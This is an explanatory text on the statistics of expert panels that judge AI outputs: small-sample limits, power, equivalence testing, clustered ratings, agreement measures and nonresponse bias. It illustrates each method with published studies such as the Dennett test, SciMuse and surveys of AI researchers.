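None of the 13 scientists said they completely trusted the AI to represent uncertain and conflicting evidence. If a share *q* of all such scientists did trust it completely, a random panel of 13 would include none of them with probability (1 − *q*)^13. This probability is 5% when *q* is 21%, so about one in five such scientists could trust the AI completely.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a panel of *n* people the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. The rule gives 23% for 13 people, 12% for 25 and 3% for 100. It is most accurate for panels of more than about 30 people. Drug regulators use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

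For AI outputs, the rule matters most for the claim that no expert found an error. It puts a limit on the share of experts who would report an error, not on the chance that the output contains one. Suppose an AI answer contains a mistake that one specialist in ten would notice. A panel of 5 would miss it 59% of the time, a panel of 13 would miss it 25% of the time, and a panel of 25 would miss it 7% of the time. If the mistake is visible only to someone who looks up a reference, and nobody has time to, a panel of any size will miss it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of "no side effects" reports to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

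### The chance of detecting a preference

When experts choose between two AI systems, a study's *power* is the probability that it will find a statistically significant preference (usually *p* below 0.05) if a preference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

Call the distance between the true preference and an even split *d*, so that *d* is 0.1 for a 60–40 preference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximate formula for the number of independent judgments needed:

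*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4*d*²)

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives 196 judgments for a 60–40 preference and 31 for a 75–25 one. A slightly more careful version accounts for the smaller variance of uneven splits and gives 194 and 29. Lee prefers 90% power, which raises the numbers to 263 and 42. Because *d* is squared, a preference half as strong needs four times as many judgments.

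For a small panel, it is easier to count the votes needed. The table uses the sign test.

| Experts | Votes for one side needed for significance | Chance of detecting a 60–40 preference | Chance of detecting a 75–25 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 11 | 6% | 33% |
| 25 | 18 | 15% | 73% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 94% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | over 99% |
| 200 | 115 | 79% | over 99% |

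If all five experts on a panel prefer the same text, *p* = 0.06, so a panel of five can't produce a significant result on a single comparison. Five is already a large panel for a health-care evaluation. A panel of 25 reaches 80% power only if the true preference is about 77–23 or stronger.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. If 60% of all experts prefer system A, a panel of 25 will find a significant preference for it about 15% of the time, and whenever it does, at least 18 of the 25 (72%) will have chosen A. If researchers publish only their significant findings, readers will see a preference of 72% or more when the true figure is 60%.

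Preferences this close are common in comparisons of AI systems. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Each pair had at least 200 clear votes, and in six pairs the preference was 60–40 or closer. The typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power.

### "No significant difference"

Suppose that 13 of 25 experts prefer text A and 12 prefer text B. The 95% Wilson interval for A's share runs from 34% to 70%, so the profession could prefer either text by about two to one. The sign test gives a *p*-value of 1, the highest possible, but this doesn't show that experts find the texts equally good.

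Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly considered that the study might have missed a real effect. Repeating a small study doesn't help if the repeat is also small. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that two studies can nearly always agree on "no effect" if both samples are small enough.

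An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the limits in advance from the smallest difference of interest. For example, researchers might decide that a preference weaker than 60–40 in either direction would not affect which system a hospital buys. If they can reject, each at the 5% level, both the hypothesis that the true share of experts preferring one system is 60% or more and the hypothesis that it is 40% or less, they may call the systems equivalent for this purpose. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, express the same rule as a requirement that the 90% confidence interval lie entirely inside the limits. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

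For 13 votes out of 25, the 90% interval is 36–67%, which extends beyond both limits. The panel has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If experts were evenly divided, a panel would need about 214 of them for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within these limits. Limits of 45% and 55% would require about 860.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) includes among its alternatives the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A 13–12 split is only 1.4 times as probable if the profession is evenly divided as it is if 60% prefer A. This is such weak evidence that someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the study should hardly change their mind.

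Google replaced the AI model during the climate study, which could have affected the estimates of efficiency. Buck and colleagues argue that the impact was limited, partly because 69% of participants perceived no meaningful difference. But according to the appendix, those nine people include some who could not separate the new model from other improvements to the tool and some who had used it too little to compare, so not all nine were reporting that nothing had changed.

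The result of an equivalence test also depends on its limits. In the Dennett test, the experts averaged 0.27 more correct answers out of ten than the blog readers, with a 95% interval of −0.59 to 1.13. Schwitzgebel and colleagues carefully write that the experts "did not detectably outperform" the blog readers. The 90% interval is about −0.45 to 0.99, so the two groups just pass as equivalent with a limit of one question in ten but fail with a limit of half a question. Anyone who chooses the limit now, knowing the result, can therefore reach either conclusion.

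### Fields with few specialists

Some fields are so small that a panel of 25 includes most of them. If 25 of the 40 specialists in a subject answer, only 15 opinions remain unknown, and the ordinary formulas overstate the uncertainty. The *finite population correction* multiplies the margin of error by:

√((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

The margin of error shrinks by a factor of √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) when *n* people respond from a population of *N*. If 25 of 40 specialists respond, the factor is √(15/39), or 0.62, so the margin shrinks by 38%. If 15 of those 25 approve of an AI output, the margin around 60% falls from 19 points to 12, giving a range of 48% to 72%. If 25 of 500 specialists respond, the margin shrinks by only 2%.

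The correction also strengthens a finding that nobody reported something. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a town where everyone who answers a survey reports no burglaries, which is better evidence that there were none if 99% of the town's people answer than if 10% do. Similarly, if 25 randomly chosen specialists out of 40 find no error in an output, it is unlikely that more than two of the 40 (5%) would have found one. The rule of three gives a limit of 12% because it assumes an unlimited population.

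The finite population correction does not address nonresponse bias, because it assumes that chance decided which 15 specialists did not answer. When researchers invite all 40 and 15 ignore the email, those 15 chose not to answer. If only 3 of them would have approved, the true share is 18 of 40, or 45%, which is below the corrected range of 48% to 72%. Without any assumption about the 15, the true share could be anywhere from 37.5%, if none of them approves, to 75%, if all of them do. That range is still informative because the response rate was high.

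The finite population correction is right for a claim about the 40 people working in the field now. If the 40 stand for anyone who might be trained in the subject, including next year's specialists, the population is no longer small and the ordinary margin of error applies.

### A few excellent judges

Researchers with small panels often argue that a few excellent judges are better than many poor ones. This is often true for questions with a right answer, such as whether a dose is safe. One specialist who is right 90% of the time is about as reliable as the majority vote of 40 people who are each right 60% of the time, provided the 40 make their mistakes independently. If they share a misconception, adding more people only makes the majority more consistently wrong. Experts can share misconceptions too, as the robot question suggests.

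Good judges also reduce the noise in a preference. Suppose careful readers prefer text A by 75–25, but half the members of a careless panel answer at random. The careless panel will prefer A by only 62.5–37.5 on average, and detecting that preference takes about 124 judges instead of 29. Lee argues that better-designed comparisons have a similar advantage, citing MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts with explicit scoring rules. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. The evidence that this makes preferences easier to detect is weaker, because preferences were no larger on MT-Bench. The median was about 82–18 on Chatbot Arena and 79–21 on MT-Bench, although the two sets of model pairs differed.

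Choosing excellent judges doesn't make a small panel more precise about how opinion divides within a profession. If 60% of leading cardiologists would approve of an AI system's advice and 40% would not, they may all have read it carefully and still disagree. A panel of 13 of them gives a confidence interval as wide as 13 students would give for the opinions of students. Researchers also usually choose the excellent judges themselves, and two research teams might choose quite different people.

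Buck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run a comparison group because they chose the most expert participants they could. Their experts were leading climate scientists, but only a minority had published on the Atlantic currents. The panel's most persuasive results were two corrections to the AI's draft that needed no statistics. The scientists removed the draft's claim of a scientific consensus that the currents were weakening, and they lowered its stated confidence that human activity was the cause from medium to low. One qualified scientist with the right references could have established either correction, and another could check it.

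## When each expert judges many outputs

The 25 experts in the Dennett test answered ten questions each, giving 250 answers. The standard error of their 51% success rate (the typical size of its chance error) is 4.3 percentage points. It would be 3.2 points if the answers had come from 250 different people. The difference is modest here, but it can be very large in studies where a few experts judge dozens of outputs.

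### What repeated answers are worth

Answers from one person tend to resemble each other. An expert who remembers Dennett's books well will get many questions right, and one who skimmed them years ago will get many wrong, so the tenth answer from either adds less than a first answer from someone new. The *design effect* is the factor by which this likeness increases the variance of the result:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

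Here *m* is the number of judgments per expert and *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*. The correlation is 0 if two answers from the same expert are no more alike than answers from different experts, and 1 if each expert always gives the same answer. The effective sample size is the total number of judgments divided by the design effect.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the experts' scores out of ten had a standard deviation of 2.16. With 25 experts, the standard error of the mean score is 2.16/√25, or 0.43 of a question, which is 4.3 percentage points. If every answer had been independent, the standard deviation would have been 1.58. The squared ratio of the two standard deviations is the design effect, about 1.87, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.10. The 250 answers are therefore equivalent to about 250/1.87, or 134, independent answers.

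Adding questions would have helped less than adding experts. With 40 questions each, the 25 experts would have given 1,000 answers, worth about 210 independent ones. No number of questions could have raised the effective sample size above 25/0.096, or about 260. Another 25 experts answering the original ten questions would have raised it to about 268.

The largest study of AI-written research ideas at the time collected far more judgments per person. *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, a system that used GPT-4 and a map of concepts from 58 million papers to propose joint projects for pairs of scientists. Research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society each rated up to 48 proposals written for them, from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). Of the 4,451 ratings, 1,107 (25%) were 4 or 5.

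If the 4,451 ratings were independent, that 25% would have a margin of error of 1.3 points. But they came from 110 people, who gave about 40 ratings each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 5 and the margin is 2.8 points. With a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible if some leaders are much more easily interested than others, the design effect is about 13 and the margin is 4.6 points. The finding that leaders were interested in roughly a quarter of the ideas holds under either assumption.

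It is less clear which leaders the 110 represent. Gu and Krenn write that they invited 110 leaders and also that 110 evaluated the ideas. Either everyone accepted, which would be remarkable for a request to rate up to 48 proposals, or the 110 are only those who took part, and the response rate is unknown. Only six of the 110 came from institutes in the social sciences and humanities, although 19 of the society's 87 institutes are in those fields.

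A small follow-up in the same paper shows how a count of judgments can mislead. Three group leaders compared 180 pairs of ideas, each with one idea from GPT-4 and one from the newer GPT-4o. They preferred the GPT-4o idea 109 times and the GPT-4 idea 56 times, with 15 draws. If 165 different people had made those choices, the odds against a split this uneven arising by chance would be thousands to one. But with only three people, a sign test gives a *p*-value of 0.25 even if all three prefer the same model. In another comparison, a single leader preferred the newer model's idea in all 11 pairs, which is good evidence of that leader's preference but not of what other leaders would prefer.

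The same correction applies when researchers plan a study. The 194 judgments needed to detect a 60–40 preference under Lee's formula must be independent. If each expert makes ten comparisons and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the study needs about 370 judgments, which means 37 experts. With 30 comparisons each, it needs about 760 judgments from 26 experts, so tripling each expert's work reduces the number of experts by only 11. Lee also considered whether researchers could get by with fewer judgments by giving some prompts more of them than others. When all types of prompt are about equally informative, as in most of the model comparisons Lee examined, no scheme does much better than allocating judgments in proportion to how common each type is.

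*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that track each rater across items with analyses that treat every item's ratings as coming from new people. Tracking raters raised the *p*-values, so differences that had looked significant became less certain. On DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, it also raised the best number of raters on one measure from 40, which is already more than most expert panels have, to 100.

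### The outputs are a sample too

The standard error of 4.3 points measures how much the result would vary if other Dennett experts answered the same ten questions. Most readers want to know something broader, such as how often experts can tell this model's answers from Dennett's on philosophical questions in general, and for that the study has a sample of only ten questions.

The experts' success rate varied widely by question. It was 80% on the question about the philosopher David Chalmers, 76% on the one about the philosopher Jerry Fodor, 72% on the self, 64% on animal suffering, 32% on free will and 20% on robots. Some of the variation came from accidental clues. Dennett referred to Chalmers and Fodor as "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames, and some participants noticed. Without those two questions, the experts' overall success rate falls from 51% to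 44%.

When every expert judges every output, the variance of the overall average has three parts:

variance = *σ*²(experts)/*E* + *σ*²(outputs)/*O* + *σ*²(rest)/(*E* × *O*)

*E* is the number of experts and *O* is the number of outputs. The *σ*² terms measure how much experts differ in their average judgment, how much outputs differ in the average judgment they receive, and how much single judgments still vary after accounting for both differences. In the Dennett test, each "output" is a question together with its set of answers.

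The six success rates above and the overall total imply that the other four questions averaged 41%. If all four were close to that, the variances are about 0.027 for experts, 0.034 for questions and 0.193 for the rest. The standard error for questions in general is then 7.3 points instead of 4.3, and the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 67%. That interval still excludes both the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% that the researchers predicted, so their main findings also hold for questions in general. More experts would not have narrowed the interval much, because with ten questions the standard error cannot fall below 5.9 points, however many experts take the test.

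The same variances show how to divide experts' time. Each row of the table gives two standard errors in percentage points, the first for a claim about the particular outputs in the study and the second for a claim about outputs of that kind in general.

| Design | Judgments | These outputs | Outputs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts, the same 10 outputs | 250 | 4 | 7 |
| 40 experts, the same 5 outputs | 200 | 4 | 9 |
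| 10 experts, the same 30 outputs | 300 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 experts, 5 different outputs each | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 experts, 30 different outputs each | 300 | 6 | 6 |

If a hospital wants opinions on five leaflets it is about to print, 40 experts judging those five are better than 10 experts judging 30. If it wants to know whether to trust the system that wrote them, the 10 experts are better, because five leaflets are weak evidence about the next hundred. The case for using more experts is stronger when experts differ a lot from one another or the outputs are nearly all alike.

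Giving each expert different outputs makes the 40-expert design the best in the table, because the study then covers 200 outputs instead of five. But when only one person judges each output, a low mark could mean a bad output or a harsh judge, and nobody can tell which. Researchers also need to assign outputs to experts at random, or the harshest judge may get the worst system's answers. A good compromise is for two experts to judge each output. Forty experts judging five each would then cover 100 outputs, and the standard error for outputs in general would be 4.5 points instead of 4.3.

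Some studies give separate groups of raters separate batches of outputs. This is easier to organise, but a harsh group then lowers the scores of its whole batch. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that this design increased the variance, and that the best number of raters for one set of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20. Mixing the assignments so that groups overlap avoids much of the problem.

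Researchers comparing several systems may need only their order, not their exact scores. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, measured how many raters were needed for the ranking of systems to closely match the one from the full data (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). It took about 200 raters with five systems and about 100 with seven. The target is easier to meet with seven because swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation to only 0.96, compared with 0.90 for five. With 200 raters, adding sentences beyond a certain number mostly narrowed the uncertainty of the scores and hardly changed the order.

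### Twenty-five ratings of ten hypotheses

A count of ratings can also be mistaken for a count of outputs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes hypotheses and tests them on data. Five professors judged some of its hypotheses about what makes a counterargument persuasive on a Reddit debating forum. According to the abstract, they reviewed 25 hypotheses and rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. According to the appendix, each professor rated five hypotheses from a random sample of ten. That makes 25 ratings of at most ten hypotheses, and the 88% is 22 of those ratings.

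The share rated worth pursuing as research is 70% in the abstract and 76% in the body. With 25 ratings, only 76% is possible, because it equals 19 ratings, while 70% would be 17.5. If the 25 ratings were independent, 19 approvals would give a 95% interval of 57–89%. If ratings from the same professor have an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 11 and the interval widens to roughly 47–92%, so slightly more than half of such professors' ratings might be unfavourable. The design was careful in other ways, since the professors had two weeks and none was an author of the paper.

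How the researchers chose the hypotheses matters more than either interval. They drew the ten at random from "the set of novel hypotheses" that the system had discovered. The sample represents that set fairly, but the 88% does not estimate how often the system's hypotheses are novel, because the researchers had already excluded those they did not consider novel.

### Measuring agreement

When several experts judge the same outputs, researchers usually report how far they agreed. The statistics for this answer slightly different questions.

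*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For ratings on a scale, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same output, and the expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the study. If these are 1.2 and 1.5, alpha is 1 − 1.2/1.5 = 0.2. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means that experts disagreed systematically. Alpha allows for any number of raters and for missing ratings. *Fleiss' kappa* makes a similar correction for chance when raters choose between categories.

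The intraclass correlation can also measure agreement between experts, if it compares ratings of the same output instead of answers from the same expert. It is then *σ*²(outputs) divided by the sum of the three variances above. A version that ignores differences in harshness leaves *σ*²(experts) out of the sum. It matters which correlation a paper reports, because a high one within outputs means that experts agree, while a high one within experts means that each expert's ratings resemble one another.

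*Kendall's W* measures only whether raters put the outputs in the same order. Each rater ranks *n* outputs, and the researcher adds up the ranks that each output received from the *k* raters. With *S* as the sum of squared distances between these totals and their average,

*W* = 12*S* / (*k*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 1/*k*, not 0, if the raters rank at random. The average correlation between two raters' rankings, (*kW* − 1)/(*k* − 1), is easier to interpret.

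In 2026, Martini, Schluessel and colleagues reported *W* for ten geriatricians who rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 common questions from older patients, in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*. The geriatricians were unpaid volunteers, and each gave 150 ratings, covering accuracy, relevance and potential harm. *W* ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, which they describe as moderate agreement. With ten raters, those values correspond to average correlations of about 0.19 and 0.58 between two geriatricians' rankings.

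Even these figures are shaky, because the researchers calculated *W* separately for each combination of disease, topic and rating scale. Only 12 of the 75 combinations had the minimum of three answers, and none had more than four. Three answers can be ranked in only six ways without ties, and ten people ranking at random would reach a *W* of 0.27 about one time in fifteen. Martini and colleagues call the analysis exploratory for this reason.

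### From one judge to a panel

A panel's average can be reliable even when its members agree poorly. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs, as experts in general would see them. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.46, three raters 0.56, eight raters 0.77, and 21 raters 0.9. The two-person panels typical in studies of clinical decision support would therefore separate good answers from bad ones rather poorly, unless a single clinician's reliability is much higher than 0.3.

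The formula assumes that the additional raters resemble the first ones. Eight members of one department may reach a reliability of 0.77 and still share a view that other departments reject. The formula also concerns only the ranking of outputs, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the world's experts approve of them.

### High agreement and correct answers

How much experts agree depends as much on the outputs as on the experts. Nearly everyone will rank an excellent answer above nonsense, but small differences in taste decide the order of two good answers. An appendix to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* shows this with AI systems that write long research answers. Experts agreed more when the comparison covered only the two most distinct systems, but not when it covered only the best ones. A study of today's strongest models can therefore show low agreement because the models are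 close in quality, even if the experts are no less careful.

The geriatricians' ratings also illustrate how ten experts can all consider three answers good and still produce a low *W*. Half of the 50 answers had an average accuracy rating of at least 4.32 out of 5, so the rankings often depended on whether someone ticked "agree" or "strongly agree".

High agreement does not prove that the judges are right. *Deep Academic Survey* (Xu, Xue et al., 2026) tested a system that writes survey articles on a research field. Three outside evaluators (two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist) ranked articles by different systems on 30 topics without knowing which system had written which. The rankings gave 72 pairwise comparisons per evaluator. All three agreed on 63 of them, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.726, which is high for a judgment of overall quality.

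The evaluators worked in AI, and nobody asked them to verify every technical claim. Nine topics were outside computer science, including battery materials and extreme weather. These were probably the subjects the evaluators knew least about, yet all three preferred the new system to the simpler competing one on all nine. They may have agreed because the two systems' articles looked different. The new system's articles averaged 47 pages and included figures, while the simpler system's averaged 14 pages and had hardly any figures. An evaluator could have recognised the systems after a few topics, even with the names removed.

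Appearance can't explain everything, because on three computing topics all three evaluators preferred the simpler system. But a shared taste for full-looking articles would raise agreement just as shared knowledge would. Martini and colleagues similarly caution about their own study that fluent text seems truer to readers and that clinicians' ratings cannot replace a check against medical guidelines.

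### When disagreement is a finding

Researchers often treat disagreement between experts as noise and average it away. This is right when the experts are trying to measure the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, such as misreading a unit, but not when they disagree for reasons the reader would want to know.

On the robot question in the Dennett test, most experts chose one of two model answers. Dennett's own answer was that smart machines don't have beliefs. Conversations with participants afterwards suggested that this seemed to conflict with his early work, which can be read as readily attributing beliefs to machines. Dennett told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, since he does think we can attribute beliefs about the pieces on the board to a chess computer. The experts' disagreement pointed to a real ambiguity in what Dennett had written, which an average score of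 20% doesn't show.

Having the same experts judge some outputs twice, weeks apart, can separate noise from lasting disagreement. If they contradict their own earlier ratings as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each expert is consistent but differs from the others, the profession is divided. A single round of ratings can't separate the two, because the *σ*²(rest) term in the variance formula combines them.

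The kind of question also helps in interpreting disagreement. Two novelists can disagree about a story and both be right, but if two clinicians disagree about whether a drug is safe with kidney disease, at least one is wrong, and a third person should look it up. Martini and colleagues interpret the variation in *W* as a difference in emphasis, not disagreement about content. That is plausible for relevance but less so for accuracy. The geriatricians agreed least on accuracy when they ranked answers about the risks of osteoporosis treatment (0.27) and about treating urinary incontinence (0.29). They agreed much better about which of the same answers were more likely to cause harm (0.57 and 0.62). It would be worth checking the answers against the guidelines to see why the geriatricians disagreed about accuracy.

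Averages can also hide a serious problem that only a minority of experts found. The geriatrics paper reports that no answer combined low accuracy with high potential harm, defined as a median below 3 for accuracy and above 3 for harm. With ten raters, four could give an answer the worst mark on both scales without moving either median past 3. For a safety question, it is more useful to know how many experts called an answer dangerous, and especially why, than to know the median.

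### Analysing all the judgments together

The simplest correct analysis first reduces each expert's answers to one number. Schwitzgebel and colleagues analysed the 25 experts' scores instead of their 250 answers. Martini and colleagues averaged each geriatrician's ratings for each disease, so their statistical tests compared ten people's averages instead of treating 500 ratings on each scale as independent. This method accounts for chance in which experts were chosen, but not in which outputs they judged.

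Xu and colleagues took a majority vote on each topic, which gave their system 27 wins and 3 losses against the simpler one. They also reported all the individual judgments, which favored their system 80 to 10. The second count adds very little information because the three evaluators were unanimous on 29 of the 30 topics: they preferred the new system on 26 and the simpler one on three. Judgments of the same topic are so similar that the 90 judgments are worth about 32 independent ones. Voting by topic accounts for chance in the choice of topics, but not for chance in the choice of evaluators, of whom there were only three.

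A *mixed model* accounts for both kinds of chance at once. It is a regression that describes each rating as the sum of an overall average, the expert's harshness or leniency, the quality of the output, and a remainder. Fitting it to the whole table of ratings gives estimates of the three variances in the formula above, even if some experts skipped some outputs. When the study compares two systems, the model should also let the preference for one system vary from expert to expert and from question to question. A model that allows only for differences in harshness will treat three people's firm opinions as 180 separate pieces of evidence, and its intervals will be too narrow.

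*Resampling* reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. To resample the Dennett test by expert, a computer draws 25 experts at random from the 25, allowing repeats, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all ten answers of each expert drawn and calculates the average. It repeats the whole process a few thousand times and reports how much the averages vary. Resampling by output does the same with the ten questions. Resampling both experts and questions each time covers both sources of chance, though it makes the interval somewhat too wide. A common mistake is to resample the 250 answers one by one, which gives the same 3.2 points as the simple formula and so understates the uncertainty.

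Neither resampling the experts nor fitting a mixed model works well with only a few experts. With three experts, there are only ten different resamples, and a mixed model can't reliably estimate how much experts differ from one another. In such studies it is better to show each expert's results separately, as Xu and colleagues did by printing every evaluator's ranking on every topic.

Studies that train a model to predict experts' ratings face the same problem. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network on 2,996 of the ratings and tested it on unseen ratings. The idea it ranked highest received a 4 or 5 in 70% of trials, compared with 23% for ideas picked at random. The paper describes repeatedly splitting the ratings at random. If the splits ignored who gave each rating, ideas rated by the same leader would be in both the training set and the test set, and the network could do well partly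 by recognising the fields of easily interested leaders. Holding back all the ratings from some leaders would test whether the network can predict a new leader's interests. Gu and Krenn published their evaluation data, so other researchers can run that test.

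## Checking whether those who answered resemble those who did not

Experts choose whether to answer an unpaid questionnaire, so researchers need evidence about how those who answered differ from those who did not. They can collect it in several ways, such as reviewing their invitation list or paying some nonrespondents to answer.

### Comparing public traits

The easiest check is to compare respondents and nonrespondents on what the researchers already know about everyone they invited. For *The impact of survey mode on the response rate*, Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood (2019) surveyed Minnesota physicians about telling patients of medical errors; 236 answered and 1,033 did not. The state licensing list gave little more than each physician's specialty and address, so the researchers compared the two groups on those. Specialists made up 57% of respondents and 52% of nonrespondents, and the researchers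 found no statistically significant difference.

That result does not rule out that specialists were substantially overrepresented, because the 95% interval for the five-point gap runs from about −2 to 12 points. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and suggest that some physicians may have declined because the subject would bring back painful memories. If so, the physicians with the most experience of medical errors may be missing, which cannot be checked with a licensing list.

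When a group is underrepresented among the respondents, the resulting bias equals the shortfall in its share multiplied by the difference between its opinion and everyone else's. A researcher therefore has to check both.

Grace and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents in their 2023 survey of AI researchers. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia, guessing where the public information was incomplete.

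| Trait | How common or likely to answer |
|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents |
| Woman | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted |
| In Asia | 84% as likely to answer as the average person contacted |

The shortfall of women has little effect on the results because only about one in ten of the people contacted were women. If women were 10% of the nonrespondents and 6.6% of the respondents, and their answers to a yes/no question differed from men's by 20 points, the survey's result would be wrong by about 0.6 points. If 40% of the nonrespondents worked in industry, a 20-point difference between people in industry and everyone else would produce an error of just under 3 points.

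The researchers then compared the groups' answers. The median estimate of the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5% in both industry and academia, so the shortage of industry researchers probably didn't affect that result. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. Since people in Asia answered less often, AI Impacts argues that this imbalance made the survey understate concern.

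Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference to respondents' answers, but that conclusion depends somewhat on how one measures seniority. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome. The share was 59% among those with 1,000 or more citations, but 48% among those who had worked in their current field for at least 20 years.

### Early and late repliers

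Researchers who know nothing about the nonrespondents can compare people who answered at once with those who answered after several reminders. J. Scott Armstrong and Terry Overton popularised this check in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 1977. They assumed that people who reply late resemble those who never reply, and used the trend from early to late answers to predict the missing ones. On data from published mail surveys, the method usually predicted the direction of the bias correctly, and its estimates of the size were more accurate than assuming no bias.

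Suppose 100 experts answer in the first week and 64 approve of a set of AI outputs. Another 50 answer after a reminder, and 26 of them (52%) approve. The trend suggests that approval among the nonrespondents is 52% or lower, and that the overall result of 60% is too high. But with groups this small, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. Many researchers find no statistically significant difference between early and late repliers and conclude that nonresponse bias is not a concern, but a survey this small cannot show that.

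The assumption that late repliers resemble people who never reply is also doubtful for questionnaires about AI. A late replier may just have been at a conference. An expert who deletes every email about AI on principle never replies, and we can't infer that expert's views from late answers. Late answers can also differ from early ones for reasons unrelated to reluctance, for example because an AI scandal was in the news that week or because people answering a fourth reminder rush through the form.

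A short survey period makes the comparison even weaker. Grace and colleagues sent most of their invitations on 15 October 2023, sent reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd, and closed the survey on the 24th, so the latest replies to those invitations came at most nine days later. Reminders did bring in many people in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts reports response rates of 8–9% in small trials of that invitation and about 17% after several reminders. Comparing people who answered before and after the reminders would at least involve two large groups. A difference between them would suggest bias, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it.

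### Asking how much respondents had thought about the topic

Surveyors can also ask respondents whether they have a special interest in the subject. The main worry about the AI Impacts surveys is that researchers who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to take part, which would inflate the estimates of risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the critics' objections.

Some critics suspect that unconcerned people quit when they saw questions about extinction. This can't have had much effect in 2023, when 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Others point out that recipients could guess the subject from the senders' names and affiliations or from links to earlier surveys. AI Impacts concedes that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

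AI Impacts' main reply is that such people are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. More importantly, respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that at most it had come up in conversation a few times, gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%.

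This is good evidence that enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence on whether dismissive researchers stayed away. Someone who thinks that talk of AI catastrophe is silly has probably thought little about it, and may also be unwilling to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI. The respondents who had thought little about the subject may therefore have been more open to the idea than nonrespondents who had thought equally little.

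The median is also not very sensitive to who responds, because many people give the same round number. AI Impacts calculates that even if roughly the least concerned 10% had dropped out or skipped the question, the corrected median would still be 5%, because the person at the 45th percentile also answered 5%. An average, or the share of people above some threshold, could have changed.

The equivalent for a questionnaire on AI outputs is to ask respondents how often they use AI in their work and whether they already have a strong opinion about it. If those without a strong opinion rate the outputs much as the others do, the result does not depend on enthusiasts and opponents. The researchers should ask these questions before showing any outputs, since a respondent who has just read ten bad answers may misremember having been neutral.

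### Asking the people who did not answer

None of these checks uses answers from nonrespondents. Researchers can get such answers by drawing a random sample of nonrespondents and trying much harder to get a reply from them, with a telephone call, an offer of payment or a single question in place of the whole form.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 invited specialists answer and 60% of them approve of the AI outputs. The researchers then pick 90 of the 900 nonrespondents at random and send each of them one output and one question. Forty-five answer, and 18 of those (40%) approve. The estimate for everyone invited becomes 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40%, or 42%. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so even a small follow-up can show that the original 60% was too high.

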